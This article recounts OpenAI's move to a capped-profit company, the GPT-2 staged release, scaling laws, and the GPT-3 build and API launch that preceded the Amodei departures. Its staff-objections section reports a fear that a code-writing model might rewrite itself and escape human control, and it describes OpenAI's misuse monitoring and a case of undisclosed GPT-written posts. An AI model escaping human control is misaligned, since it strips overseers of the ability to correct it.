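# The GPT-3 launch dispute at OpenAI and the departures that founded Anthropic

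## OpenAI in 2019 and 2020: its mission, money and leaders

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. In June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, it began selling access to GPT-3, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. Dario Amodei, who had led the research on GPT-3, left at the end of that year with his sister Daniela and a group of colleagues. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Those involved and people who have written about them have given several reasons for the break: the sale of GPT-3, the company's deal with Microsoft, distrust among its executives, and a belief that its leaders took the dangers of AI too lightly.

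### From a nonprofit to a capped profit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its backers, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, committed $1 billion. In its founding post, OpenAI (2015) described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and promised to encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code. Altman had already proposed an exception in a November email to Musk, suggesting bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI (2024) published this email and many others while Musk was suing the company, so the selection favors its side, but the emails were written at the time of the events.

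The price of computing power made the nonprofit plan hard to sustain. In 2017, while training a program to play the video game Dota 2, OpenAI's researchers concluded that progress depended mostly on how large an experiment they could run quickly. That July, Ilya Sutskever, then research director, wrote to Musk and the technology chief, Greg Brockman, that he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that the hardware needed to reach human-level AI would cost less than $10 billion. The total commitment to OpenAI in 2015 had been $1 billion. By OpenAI's account, its leaders and Musk agreed that summer to create a for-profit company, then fell out when Musk demanded majority ownership and the post of chief executive. Musk resigned in February 2018.

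Two months later the company published a charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported as a turn towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defined AGI in the charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It said its primary duty was to humanity, promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. It also expected to need "substantial resources".

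In March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money and give employees a stake (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the original nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Five of the eight directors at the time were outsiders.

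OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that it would for now focus on developing new technologies, "not commercial products". The filings that Fortune (2026) reviewed for 2018 and 2019 still contained the founding phrase about financial return. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned to license some of its technology instead. Within eleven months it was offering a product. The charter had allowed for raising money, but anyone who had joined OpenAI because of those two announcements could fairly say that the plan had changed.

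### Language models and the GPT-2 precedent

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. Given an opening passage, called a prompt, it adds a likely next word, then another, until it has written a continuation. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters.

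*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, put the computation used to train it at several thousand petaflop/s-days, compared with tens for GPT-2. (One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a day.) The title refers to the larger model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. A user who wanted translations could type in a few sentences with their translations, then a new sentence, and GPT-3 would often translate it with no further training. One model could therefore serve many purposes, which made it much easier to sell.

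A developer can let outsiders use such a model in two ways. It can publish the weights, which are essentially the model's parameters. Anyone with suitable computers can then copy, alter and run the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Or it can keep the model on its own servers and offer an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends text and receives text in return. The developer can charge for an API, monitor how customers use it and cut them off. Both are forms of deployment, which means letting people outside the company use the model. Commercialization, or earning money from the model, is a separate step, but OpenAI did both at once with GPT-3.

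OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company feared people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI published only a small version, about 8% of the full size, and cited the charter's line about publishing less. It described the decision as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the policy director Jack Clark, and Sutskever were among the seven people who wrote the post. The first three later left for Anthropic, while Sutskever stayed. In early 2019, at least, caution about release did not divide the company along the lines of the later split.

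OpenAI moved from withholding GPT-2 to what it called a staged release. It released a version with 124 million parameters first, then one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model followed on 5 November, the day Synced published *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI defended the gaps as time to study risks and benefits before releasing the next size.

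Outside partners did some of that study. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, a result that OpenAI said made it more cautious. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But by August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies. When the Cornell researchers compared model sizes, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, so withholding only the full model offered little protection. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full model, but conceded that it could not know of every threat.

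Researchers disagreed about what the staged release had achieved. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quoted Vanya Cohen, who had rebuilt GPT-2 himself and thought that withholding it mainly slowed work on countermeasures. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in staging the release of a model so easy to copy, but some value in the precedent. Clark made a similar case for the precedent, arguing that the field would one day need examples of how to handle dangerous research and that somebody had to create them if none existed.

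Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the fear over GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" that nevertheless led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the policy of releasing each generation of models so that society can adjust to it. He wrote this seven years later as head of a business built on that policy, and the harmlessness of GPT-2 is weak evidence of how to treat a model a hundred times larger. In 2020, a member of staff could take GPT-2 as proof either that a laboratory can hold a model back for months while it studies the risks, or that the worry had been overdone. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opened by pointing out that a company that had withheld its text generator for fear of misuse now wanted to sell the technology.

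### The people

In 2020, Altman was chief executive, Brockman was chairman and chief technology officer, and Sutskever was chief scientist. All three were co-founders, and in March 2019 they were the only employees on the board. Mira Murati led the introduction of the API and signed its announcement with Brockman and their colleague Peter Welinder. At the end of 2020 she took charge of research, product and partnerships.

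Dario Amodei, who has a doctorate in biophysics, joined OpenAI from Google in mid-2016. He became vice president of research around the end of 2019 and set OpenAI's research direction jointly with Sutskever. The list of contributions in the GPT-3 paper ends with the line that he "designed and led the research". Daniela Amodei joined in 2018 from the payments company Stripe, where Brockman had also worked. She started as an engineering manager and went on to run personnel and then safety and policy. Fortune's *Daniela Amodei* lists her as a senior vice president, while other accounts list her as a vice president.

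Three other future founders of Anthropic played a large part in GPT-3. Tom Brown is the first of the paper's 31 authors and helped build the large models and the systems that trained them. Jared Kaplan, of Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, had predicted with Sam McCandlish that a giant language model would keep improving. They based this on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. Clark led the paper's analysis of ethical impacts. The staff around Dario Amodei who worried most about advanced AI, called the safety group below, were largely the same people who had built GPT-3.

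Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that took the risks of AI seriously early on. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. The arrangement gave Karnofsky a board seat and a role in overseeing safety and governance. He was also Daniela Amodei's husband, and had shared a house with her and Dario before any of the three had a role at OpenAI. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that Anthropic has since hired him to work on its safety strategy. These ties gave him an unusually good view of the split and a personal stake in how people understand it.

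### Four explanations that overlap

The accounts of the departures come down to four explanations:

- The *deployment argument*: the group left because OpenAI released or sold GPT-3 too early or with too few safeguards.
- The *governance argument*: it left over who could make, check or block the company's decisions.
- The *safety-prioritization argument*: it left because OpenAI's leaders gave the risks of advanced AI too little weight.
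- *Leadership conflict*: it left because of disputes among the executives over trust, credit, reporting lines and control of projects.

Disagreements about a release are hard to separate from disagreements about who decides. Suppose a researcher wants to keep a model inside the company for another six months and the chief executive overrules him. The researcher objects to the release, but he may also think that one person should not have the final say, or that the decision shows how the company ranks safety against revenue. If he already distrusts the chief executive, he will see the decision as another reason to. Altman had linked releases to the question of who decides in 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he proposed that dangerous releases require the board's consent.

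The best-sourced journalistic account, a 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin that To Vima republished, also describes mixed motives. Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies and wrote that Anthropic's founders left over safety, but also over "power and credit". Their sources are mostly anonymous, and both companies were by then worth more than $300 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic gains if customers believe that its founders left on principle, while OpenAI gains if customers think they left out of ambition.

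The four explanations imply different remedies, which helps in judging between them. A delay or tighter access would have addressed the deployment concern. A veto or a new reporting line would have addressed the governance concern, and more people, money and time spent on risk would have addressed the concern about safety priorities. Perhaps only a change of people would have resolved a leadership conflict. What the group asked for in 2020 and what it built afterwards are therefore better evidence than the reasons its members gave years later.

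| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its charter |
| 14 February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full model |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces its capped-profit company |
| 22 July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI |
| 5 November 2019 | OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI opens its API in a private test |
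| 22 September 2020 | OpenAI announces a GPT-3 licence for Microsoft |
| 29 December 2020 | OpenAI announces Dario Amodei's departure |
| May 2021 | Anthropic launches publicly |

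## Why Amodei wanted GPT-3 built quickly but not released at once

Amodei did as much as anyone to bring GPT-3 into existence. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* reports that some people in Silicon Valley regard him as a visionary who pioneered the project. But according to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), he argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible without immediately releasing the result to outsiders. *Gods and Demons*, the book's tenth chapter, describes this as accelerating AI development "while throttling AI adoption".

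Amodei reasoned roughly that people could not teach a language model their values until they could hold a real conversation with it, and the models of 2018 were too weak for that. The scaling laws suggested that models would keep improving as they grew. Larger models would also be more dangerous, and other laboratories would build them sooner or later. If OpenAI built them well before its rivals did, it could use the time before the others caught up for safety work. He therefore thought OpenAI should build quickly and release slowly.

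### Training on human feedback

The conversation mattered because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way to train a program on people's judgments when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. Paul Christiano, Amodei, Tom Brown and others described an early version in June 2017. People watched pairs of short clips of a program at work and chose the clip they preferred from each pair. A second program learned to predict their choices, and the researchers then trained the first to do what the second predicted people would prefer. By judging less than 1% of what the program did, people could train it to play Atari games and move simulated robots. One of Amodei's teams trained a simulated figure to do backflips.

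A backflip is easy to judge and raises no moral questions. Amodei wanted to try RLHF on language, but GPT-1, OpenAI's first model in the series, had only about 100 million parameters and was too limited. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* reported a similar account from a 2025 podcast interview, in which he said that RLHF had not worked on models as small as GPT-1, so his team scaled up to GPT-2 and GPT-3 to test it.

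By 2025 Amodei was running a company that marketed itself on safety, so he had an obvious reason to describe GPT-3 as a by-product of safety research. His 2019 remark is better evidence, since he made it before GPT-3 existed and before the quarrel over its release. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues also named learning an objective from humans as a promising next step. The motive looks genuine. But it does not explain why the model had to be a hundred times larger than GPT-2, because nobody knew how large a model would have to be to hold a conversation about values. The case for the jump in size rested on the scaling laws and the wish for a lead.

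### What the scaling laws predicted

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) reported the results of training language models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Four of its ten authors, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei had "provided guidance throughout the project".

They measured each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have a loss of about 2.3, and one that always gave it a 20% chance would have a loss of about 1.6.

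Given enough text and enough training, they found that loss fell with size along a power law:

L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only convert tokens into numbers, and Nc is a constant of about 88 trillion. Because the exponent is small, the loss falls slowly as N grows. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a 5% reduction.

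To compare the two models, one can divide GPT-3's loss by GPT-2's, and the constant cancels out:

L(175 billion) / L(1.5 billion) = (1.5 / 175)^0.076 ≈ 0.70

By this formula, GPT-3's loss would be about 30% lower, falling from roughly 2.3 to 1.6. This means the model would typically give the right token a 20% chance instead of 10%. The estimate is idealized because it assumes that training continues until the model stops improving. Returns also diminish quickly, since another 30% cut would take a model of about 20 trillion parameters.

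The reliability of the curve mattered more for Amodei's purposes than its slope, because it let a laboratory estimate what it would get for its money before spending it. Kaplan and colleagues also advised spending most of any extra money on larger models. They calculated that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about five times larger and train it on only twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. These calculations implied ever more expensive models, which later gave the group a reason to leave quickly.

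Building GPT-3 was still a gamble because it would be more than a hundred times larger than any model in the study. The researchers acknowledged that they had no solid theory to explain the pattern, which made it hard to know when to trust it. They calculated that their formulas must begin to contradict one another at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as "still many orders of magnitude away". GPT-3, whose paper appeared four months later, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

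The gamble succeeded. Brown and colleagues increased computation by another factor of a hundred and found that loss still followed the power law, with at most a slight departure. Six years later, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) provided a partial theory, which uses two statistical properties of language to predict how fast loss falls as a model gets more text. The theory does not cover the exponent for model size used above.

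Lower loss also does not guarantee that a model has a particular skill. Hu, Pan and colleagues found in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) that performance on some individual tasks levels off or even gets worse as models grow, although overall loss can follow a smooth curve. Kaplan and colleagues had raised a related worry in 2020, that smooth progress in loss could hide seemingly sudden changes in ability. Amodei therefore could not use the curve to predict whether GPT-3 would be able to discuss values, or what dangerous abilities it might acquire. Someone would have to build the model and examine it to find out, which was a reason both to build it and not to release it straight away.

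### The case for one large jump

Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, then the most powerful available for this kind of training. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to use all of them at once on a single model. At the time, researchers called a model large if it had taken a few dozen chips to train, and doctoral students at MIT and Stanford counted themselves lucky to have ten. (Brown and colleagues wrote that they trained GPT-3 on "part of" a Microsoft cluster, so he may not have got everything he asked for.)

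Many of Amodei's colleagues doubted that a large jump in scale would work. Others thought it might, but preferred to scale up gradually because they considered that more measured, scientific and predictable. OpenAI had already built a somewhat larger version of GPT-2 in the spring of 2019 and could have continued in steps of that size. Each step would have let researchers see what a new model could do before the company paid for the next. But Amodei thought a rival could quickly match a modest improvement, so OpenAI needed to build the biggest model it could if it wanted a long lead.

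Amodei would not give way, and the other leaders supported him. According to Hao, they had their own reasons: Sutskever wanted to test his belief that this type of model would keep improving with size, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to attempt the most ambitious project possible. None of these reasons required OpenAI to delay the release, and keeping the model private would do little for the company's profile. The other leaders had agreed to build quickly without necessarily accepting Amodei's reason for doing so, and he would need their agreement again to hold the model back.

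### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3 was largely a bigger GPT-2, with nearly the same design. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its kind. Each version learned from 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with books and Wikipedia added. The team had tried to remove standard test questions and answers from this text, but a bug left some in. Retraining would have cost too much, so the researchers estimated their effect and found it small in most cases.

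They then tested the models with prompts that contained an instruction, either alone or with some worked examples (usually 10 to 100). The table compares GPT-3's scores with the best earlier results, most of which came from systems trained specifically for the task.

| Test | Instruction only | With examples | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 86.4% | 68.0% |
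| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3% | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| HellaSwag (choose the best ending) | 78.9% | 79.3% | 85.6% |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4% | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6% | 29.9% | 44.5% |

Examples helped in every case, but the results were uneven. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it could not spell words backwards. The arithmetic results were the most surprising. With examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly and got 80% of three-digit additions right. The next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of two-digit sums right and almost nothing harder. OpenAI had not trained either model separately on arithmetic. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop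 about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came only from a larger model and more text.

The result most relevant to release was about fake news. The researchers showed about 80 Americans a set of short news articles, some by people and some by GPT-3, and asked which were which. The readers were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. With articles from a deliberately bad model, readers were right 86% of the time. GPT-3 articles of about 500 words were just as hard to identify as the short ones. Brown and colleagues called this "a concerning milestone", and listed spam, phishing, fraudulent essays and disinformation among the possible misuses.

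Even so, the researchers did not think the danger was immediate. They had been watching online forums where people discuss disinformation and computer fraud, and had found a burst of talk after GPT-2 but no successful use of it. Professional threat analysts told them that well-funded groups, such as those working for governments, had not visibly changed their methods either. Language models were still too erratic. If a propaganda bot wrote nonsense even 1% of the time, somebody would have to check everything it produced. The researchers expected models to eventually become consistent and easy to steer, which would attract more interest from malicious users.

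Both sides of a debate about release could use this analysis, since it suggested that releasing GPT-3 would cause little harm at first but that the risk would grow with each improvement. It also showed a difficulty in Amodei's plan. He wanted a large model so that he could apply RLHF to it, and RLHF, if it worked, would make the model more consistent and easier to steer. This would remove the faults that made GPT-3 unattractive to propagandists, as well as those that made it hard to sell.

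### Whether the lead could last

Delay is useful only if rivals cannot catch up in the meantime, and the team that wanted a lead published much of what a rival would need. The scaling laws paper showed any company with enough money roughly what it could expect to gain from a larger model. The GPT-3 paper gave the number of layers, the training settings and the mix of text. OpenAI kept the model itself, but withholding GPT-2 had not stopped outsiders from rebuilding it. GPT-3's protection was mainly the cost of the computing power, which Google, for one, could afford. Ideas also spread when researchers changed employers. Hao reports that Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to Google's laboratory DeepMind in 2019, took with him a memo on the benefits of scaling up language models and circulated it there.

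Publishing let outsiders examine the evidence on bias and misuse, and researchers expect to publish. But a group that wanted a lead had a strong reason to apply the charter's statement about publishing less to its own papers.

Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering the field, expanded this point into a broader attack in 2025. He called Amodei's circle "moderate accelerationists" and asked why they had shown competitors that scaling up models worked if they wanted time for safety work. He also doubted that anyone else would have moved so fast, citing Hao's report that Google's leaders refused to concentrate their computing power on one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. He thought RLHF mostly made models presentable enough to sell. He guessed that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later, and he held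 Amodei's circle responsible for much of that acceleration.

Ellen said that he was not offering a balanced analysis. He believes that nobody can keep AGI safe, so no lead would have been long enough to satisfy him. He also relies heavily on Hao. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company, but did not go into detail.

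Amodei's opponents mainly reply that others would have scaled up anyway. The figures in the GPT-3 paper give this some support. Between 2018 and early 2020, the largest models of this type grew from about 100 million parameters to 17 billion, and companies other than OpenAI built the last few. At that rate, somebody would have reached GPT-3's size within a year or so. But OpenAI had contributed to that growth with GPT-1 and GPT-2, and Google's hesitation suggests that a company could have the money and knowledge to build such a model and still not do it. OpenAI probably did make large models arrive sooner, but both sides are guessing about whether it was by one year or five.

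People who work on AI safety have had the same argument about RLHF. In the discussion under Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant argued that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have developed RLHF or something equally good without the safety researchers' help. Another replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of investment.

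Christiano has defended early scaling on different grounds. He recalls that people at OpenAI worried about a "hardware overhang", meaning that if laboratories held back while chips improved, somebody could later use all the spare computing power to make one sudden, disruptive leap. Building large models sooner would spread the change out. He guesses that this did more good than all the additional work safety researchers would have done if AI had progressed more slowly. Ellen answers that buying chips to use up the overhang leads manufacturers to make more of them.

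The argument closest to Amodei's own reasoning is that safety researchers need capable models to work on. If RLHF failed on GPT-1, they could learn little by staying with models of that size. Some also argue that if everyone worried about the risks avoided this research, only less worried people would do it. These are good reasons to have built GPT-3 but much weaker reasons to have published the method, since Amodei's team could have tested RLHF on a large model without telling competitors how to make one.

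Amodei could make sure that OpenAI built the model quickly, but the plan also depended on a delayed release, which he could not enforce. In the interview that The Decoder reported, he said that people above him decided the company's release strategy. *Gods and Demons* notes that the scaling laws and RLHF both began as safety projects, and that many of the people who cared most about safety came to feel that Altman had used their work for the opposite purpose.

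## How OpenAI launched the GPT-3 API and what staff objected to

OpenAI did not build GPT-3 to sell it. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's 2022 Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI laboratories share their work, gives the fullest account of how the model became a product. Shevlane interviewed 42 people in the field between 2019 and 2021, including OpenAI employees, whom he gave pseudonyms. One of them, "Cameron", said that researchers set up an API for their colleagues in about January 2020 because they had noticed that they learned more about a large model when more people in the company played with it. Cameron did not think the API had started as a commercial project, but people soon realized that it "might be good enough to be like a product". OpenAI also had "a slight incentive to try and make some money", because earning something would help its relationship with Microsoft, with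 which it had signed an agreement the year before.

The researchers wanted GPT-3 to attract little notice. Cameron said they had the model for a long time before they published the paper. They held it back for some months because of concerns about AGI, and felt constant pressure because somebody else might publish first. They aimed for "a really big, dull paper", filled it with graphs and analysis, gave plenty of space to the model's weaknesses, and wrote no blog post. But about two weeks after the paper came out, OpenAI announced the GPT-3 API, a product that needed publicity.

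### From private test to open sign-up

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI invited developers to apply to try its API in a private beta. The Next Web reported that the trial would at first be free and last two months. At least eight companies had already tried the API, including Reddit, the study-aid company Quizlet and the chatbot maker Replika, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*.

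In mid-July, early users began to post what they had made. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets mentioning GPT-3 from 12 to 22 July. They rose from almost none at the start to about 900 every three hours by 20 July. The most popular tweets showed the model writing working software. VentureBeat's *The promise and shortcomings of OpenAI's GPT-3* noted that some people contrasted the launch with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2. Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World* (2020) reported that Facebook's head of AI suggested OpenAI had released the API too early. Altman, who thought the hype was "way too much", replied by pointing to the private test and the safety review.

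By 22 September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications, OpenAI (2020) wrote in the post that also announced Microsoft's licence for GPT-3. It began charging customers that autumn. In March 2021 it said that tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. The model was by then generating about 4.5 billion words a day. On 18 November 2021, OpenAI (2021) ended the waitlist for developers in the countries it supported, and credited progress with its safeguards. By early 2022, according to Shevlane, a dollar bought very roughly 10,000 words from the largest model, counting both the customer's text and GPT-3's. (A price per token that he gives in a footnote works out at least three times cheaper.)

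### How OpenAI controlled what customers did

In late 2020, a company that wanted to use GPT-3 to draft replies to its customers' emails first had to apply for access and wait. Once approved, its engineers could experiment through their own software or on a web page where they typed a prompt and read the result. OpenAI had to review the company's program before the public could use it.

OpenAI (2020) explained in its launch post that reviewers asked how risky a program was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. They paid particular attention to how open-ended the program was. They were likely to approve one that only drafted replies for an employee to read before sending, but unlikely to approve one that let strangers generate any text they liked, because OpenAI considered such programs especially easy to misuse. Reviewers could also ask for changes, such as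 making users log in.

OpenAI kept monitoring programs after approving them. Its staff sometimes obtained test accounts and tried to make a program misbehave, and people from the policy and safety teams discussed doubtful cases at a regular meeting. The company limited how much text each customer could generate. It also ran classifiers, which sort text into categories, on GPT-3's output. One checked for political content so that OpenAI would notice if somebody used the model to write election propaganda.

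Developers could use some of these tools themselves. Cameron said OpenAI assumed developers were "well-intentioned but lazy" and tried to give them safety tools that also made their work easier. By November 2021 these included a free content filter. As a last resort, OpenAI could end a customer's access.

Some of these safeguards did not exist in June 2020. At the launch, OpenAI promised to cut off anyone who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (faking grassroots support), but wrote that it was still building tools to control what the model produced. The launch post describes the reviews, but OpenAI updated it on 18 September, so some of the rules may have been added after the launch.

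That summer, Liam Porr, an undergraduate at the University of California, Berkeley, had no access to GPT-3 but found a doctoral student willing to run his prompts. For two weeks he posted roughly one self-help article a day, written almost entirely by GPT-3, without disclosing this. One reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. OpenAI did not intervene, and Porr stopped because he had made his point. He told Shevlane that nothing in the text would have revealed what he was doing. A self-help article is harmless if its readers know that a program wrote it, but OpenAI could not tell whether they knew, because it could see only the text and not where it was posted.

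### OpenAI's public case

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. The revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Models of this size were so expensive to run that only larger companies could have used the weights, while smaller businesses could afford an API. OpenAI could also respond if customers misused the model, which it could not do once people had downloaded the weights.

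The argument about access was a good one. EleutherAI, a volunteer group trying to build a free equivalent of GPT-3, published a 2.7-billion-parameter model, less than a sixtieth of GPT-3's size. Connor Leahy, one of its leading members, told Shevlane that people constantly complained that they could not use even that model. He estimated that the hardware to run GPT-3 would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

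The argument about misuse depended on nobody else publishing a model as good as GPT-3. Outsiders had rebuilt GPT-2 within months. Cameron guessed that OpenAI had "a year, at best". But by February 2022, EleutherAI had reached only 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size, largely because it could not get enough chips. OpenAI therefore kept the power to withdraw GPT-3 for longer than at least one of its staff expected.

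But OpenAI's three reasons mostly explain why it chose an API over publication. Many AI researchers expected laboratories to publish their models, so OpenAI had to explain why it would not. Amodei, however, wanted to keep GPT-3 inside the company for a time, which would have prevented outside misuse more completely than any review. Of the three reasons, the need for revenue was the main one against waiting.

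OpenAI had another argument against it, writing in the same post that deploying powerful AI safely would be "hard to get right" and that it needed to see what problems arose when people used its models in the real world. In a July 2021 panel discussion quoted by Shevlane, Altman criticized the idea of building a very powerful system "in a vacuum" and releasing it only once its makers were sure it was safe. "I do not think that will work," he said. Amodei hoped to use OpenAI's lead to study a model before releasing it to outsiders, but Altman thought the company could not learn enough until they had access.

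This argument is stronger for an API than for published weights, because OpenAI could correct its mistakes. But it can easily be used to justify too broad a release, since it supports giving access to tens of thousands of developers as much as to a few dozen testers. It also leaves open how much a laboratory should find out on its own first.

### What the staff objected to

No internal document from 2020 arguing against the launch appears to be public. OpenAI has published many of its leaders' emails from 2015 to 2018, but this dispute is known only from later testimony, most of it in Hao's book. Even if accurate, that testimony cannot show how forcefully anyone objected before 11 June or exactly what they proposed instead.

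SuperSummary's study guide to Hao's *Empire of AI* has the most detailed list of the objections. According to the guide, Amodei and others concerned with safety thought OpenAI was not checking carefully enough whether its larger models could do harm. GPT-3's ability to write code especially worried them, because a program that could write good code might one day rewrite its own and escape human control. After the launch they kept asking for tighter controls but mostly didn't get them.

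The guide is not a reliable substitute for the book. It calls Amodei the head of safety, when he was vice president of research, and it blames a games company for abusive stories that its players produced. Hao's chapter *Gods and Demons* broadly supports the guide's account. She writes that Anthropic's founders "fundamentally disagreed" with Altman and other executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilization. She also lists code generation among the projects that began as safety work and later helped make OpenAI a commercial success. The chapter does not mention a fear that GPT-3 would rewrite itself, so that claim rests on the guide.

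GPT-3 could not have done it, because it only produced text, and any program it wrote did nothing until somebody ran it. The fear makes more sense if it was about later models, and about a company that was getting into the habit of selling each new one. OpenAI later turned the ability to write code into a business, introducing a coding model called Codex in 2021 in partnership with Microsoft and the programming site GitHub.

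There is little evidence that anyone objected to selling AI in principle. Amodei has since said that he took part in commercializing GPT-3, and none of the reported complaints was that OpenAI should never have a product. He objected to the timing and wanted to delay the release, and the launch clearly went against his wishes. The public announcement came five months after the internal research tool and only two weeks after the paper.

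The complaint about safeguards is harder to assess. OpenAI kept a waitlist, reviewed every application and could cut off customers, which was strict for a software company. An OpenAI staff member whom Shevlane calls "Robin" thought few companies with APIs supervised their customers so closely. The safety staff may have wanted stricter versions of the same controls, or they may have thought no controls would be adequate until OpenAI understood the model better, in which case they were also objecting to the timing.

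### The "foregone conclusion" charge

The most serious accusation was about how OpenAI had made the decision. Hao reports that members of the group believed Altman had made the deployment of GPT-3 "a foregone conclusion", as he had with the Microsoft deal, and had manipulated people who disagreed into thinking they had a real say until it was too late to change anything. More than one member of the group, including Amodei, raised concerns about his behavior with individual board members.

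If this is accurate, a better outcome on GPT-3 would not have satisfied them. They could have lost an argument for a delay and still taken part in the decision, but not if Altman had already settled the matter privately. That would also have given them reason to distrust the next consultation. *Gods and Demons* describes the same complaint more broadly, as a belief that Altman told people what they wanted to hear to win their agreement.

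But the charge concerns Altman's intentions, and it comes from people who had fallen out with him. Cameron's account of the API's origins only partly supports it. He recalled that researchers built a tool and their colleagues noticed it might sell, which does not sound like a plan imposed from above. Altman could still have committed the company to a launch at some point in the spring while letting the discussion continue.

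The decision could also have become hard to reverse without any deception. By June, at least eight companies had tried the API, and some were presumably building on it. OpenAI also had costs to cover and an investor to impress. All of this made cancellation more awkward. A researcher who joined the argument in May might reasonably have felt it was already over. Nobody has published the evidence needed to distinguish this from manipulation, which would include when Altman promised the API to customers or to Microsoft and what he was telling the safety group at the time.

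When Shevlane finished his thesis in 2022, the people who had left OpenAI had not publicly criticized it. Many onlookers had still inferred that the group left because commercial incentives conflicted with reducing the risks of AI, usually citing the API as an example. The explanation that they left over deployment therefore began at least partly as a guess, which is a reason to be careful with later accounts that repeat it.

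### What customers did with GPT-3

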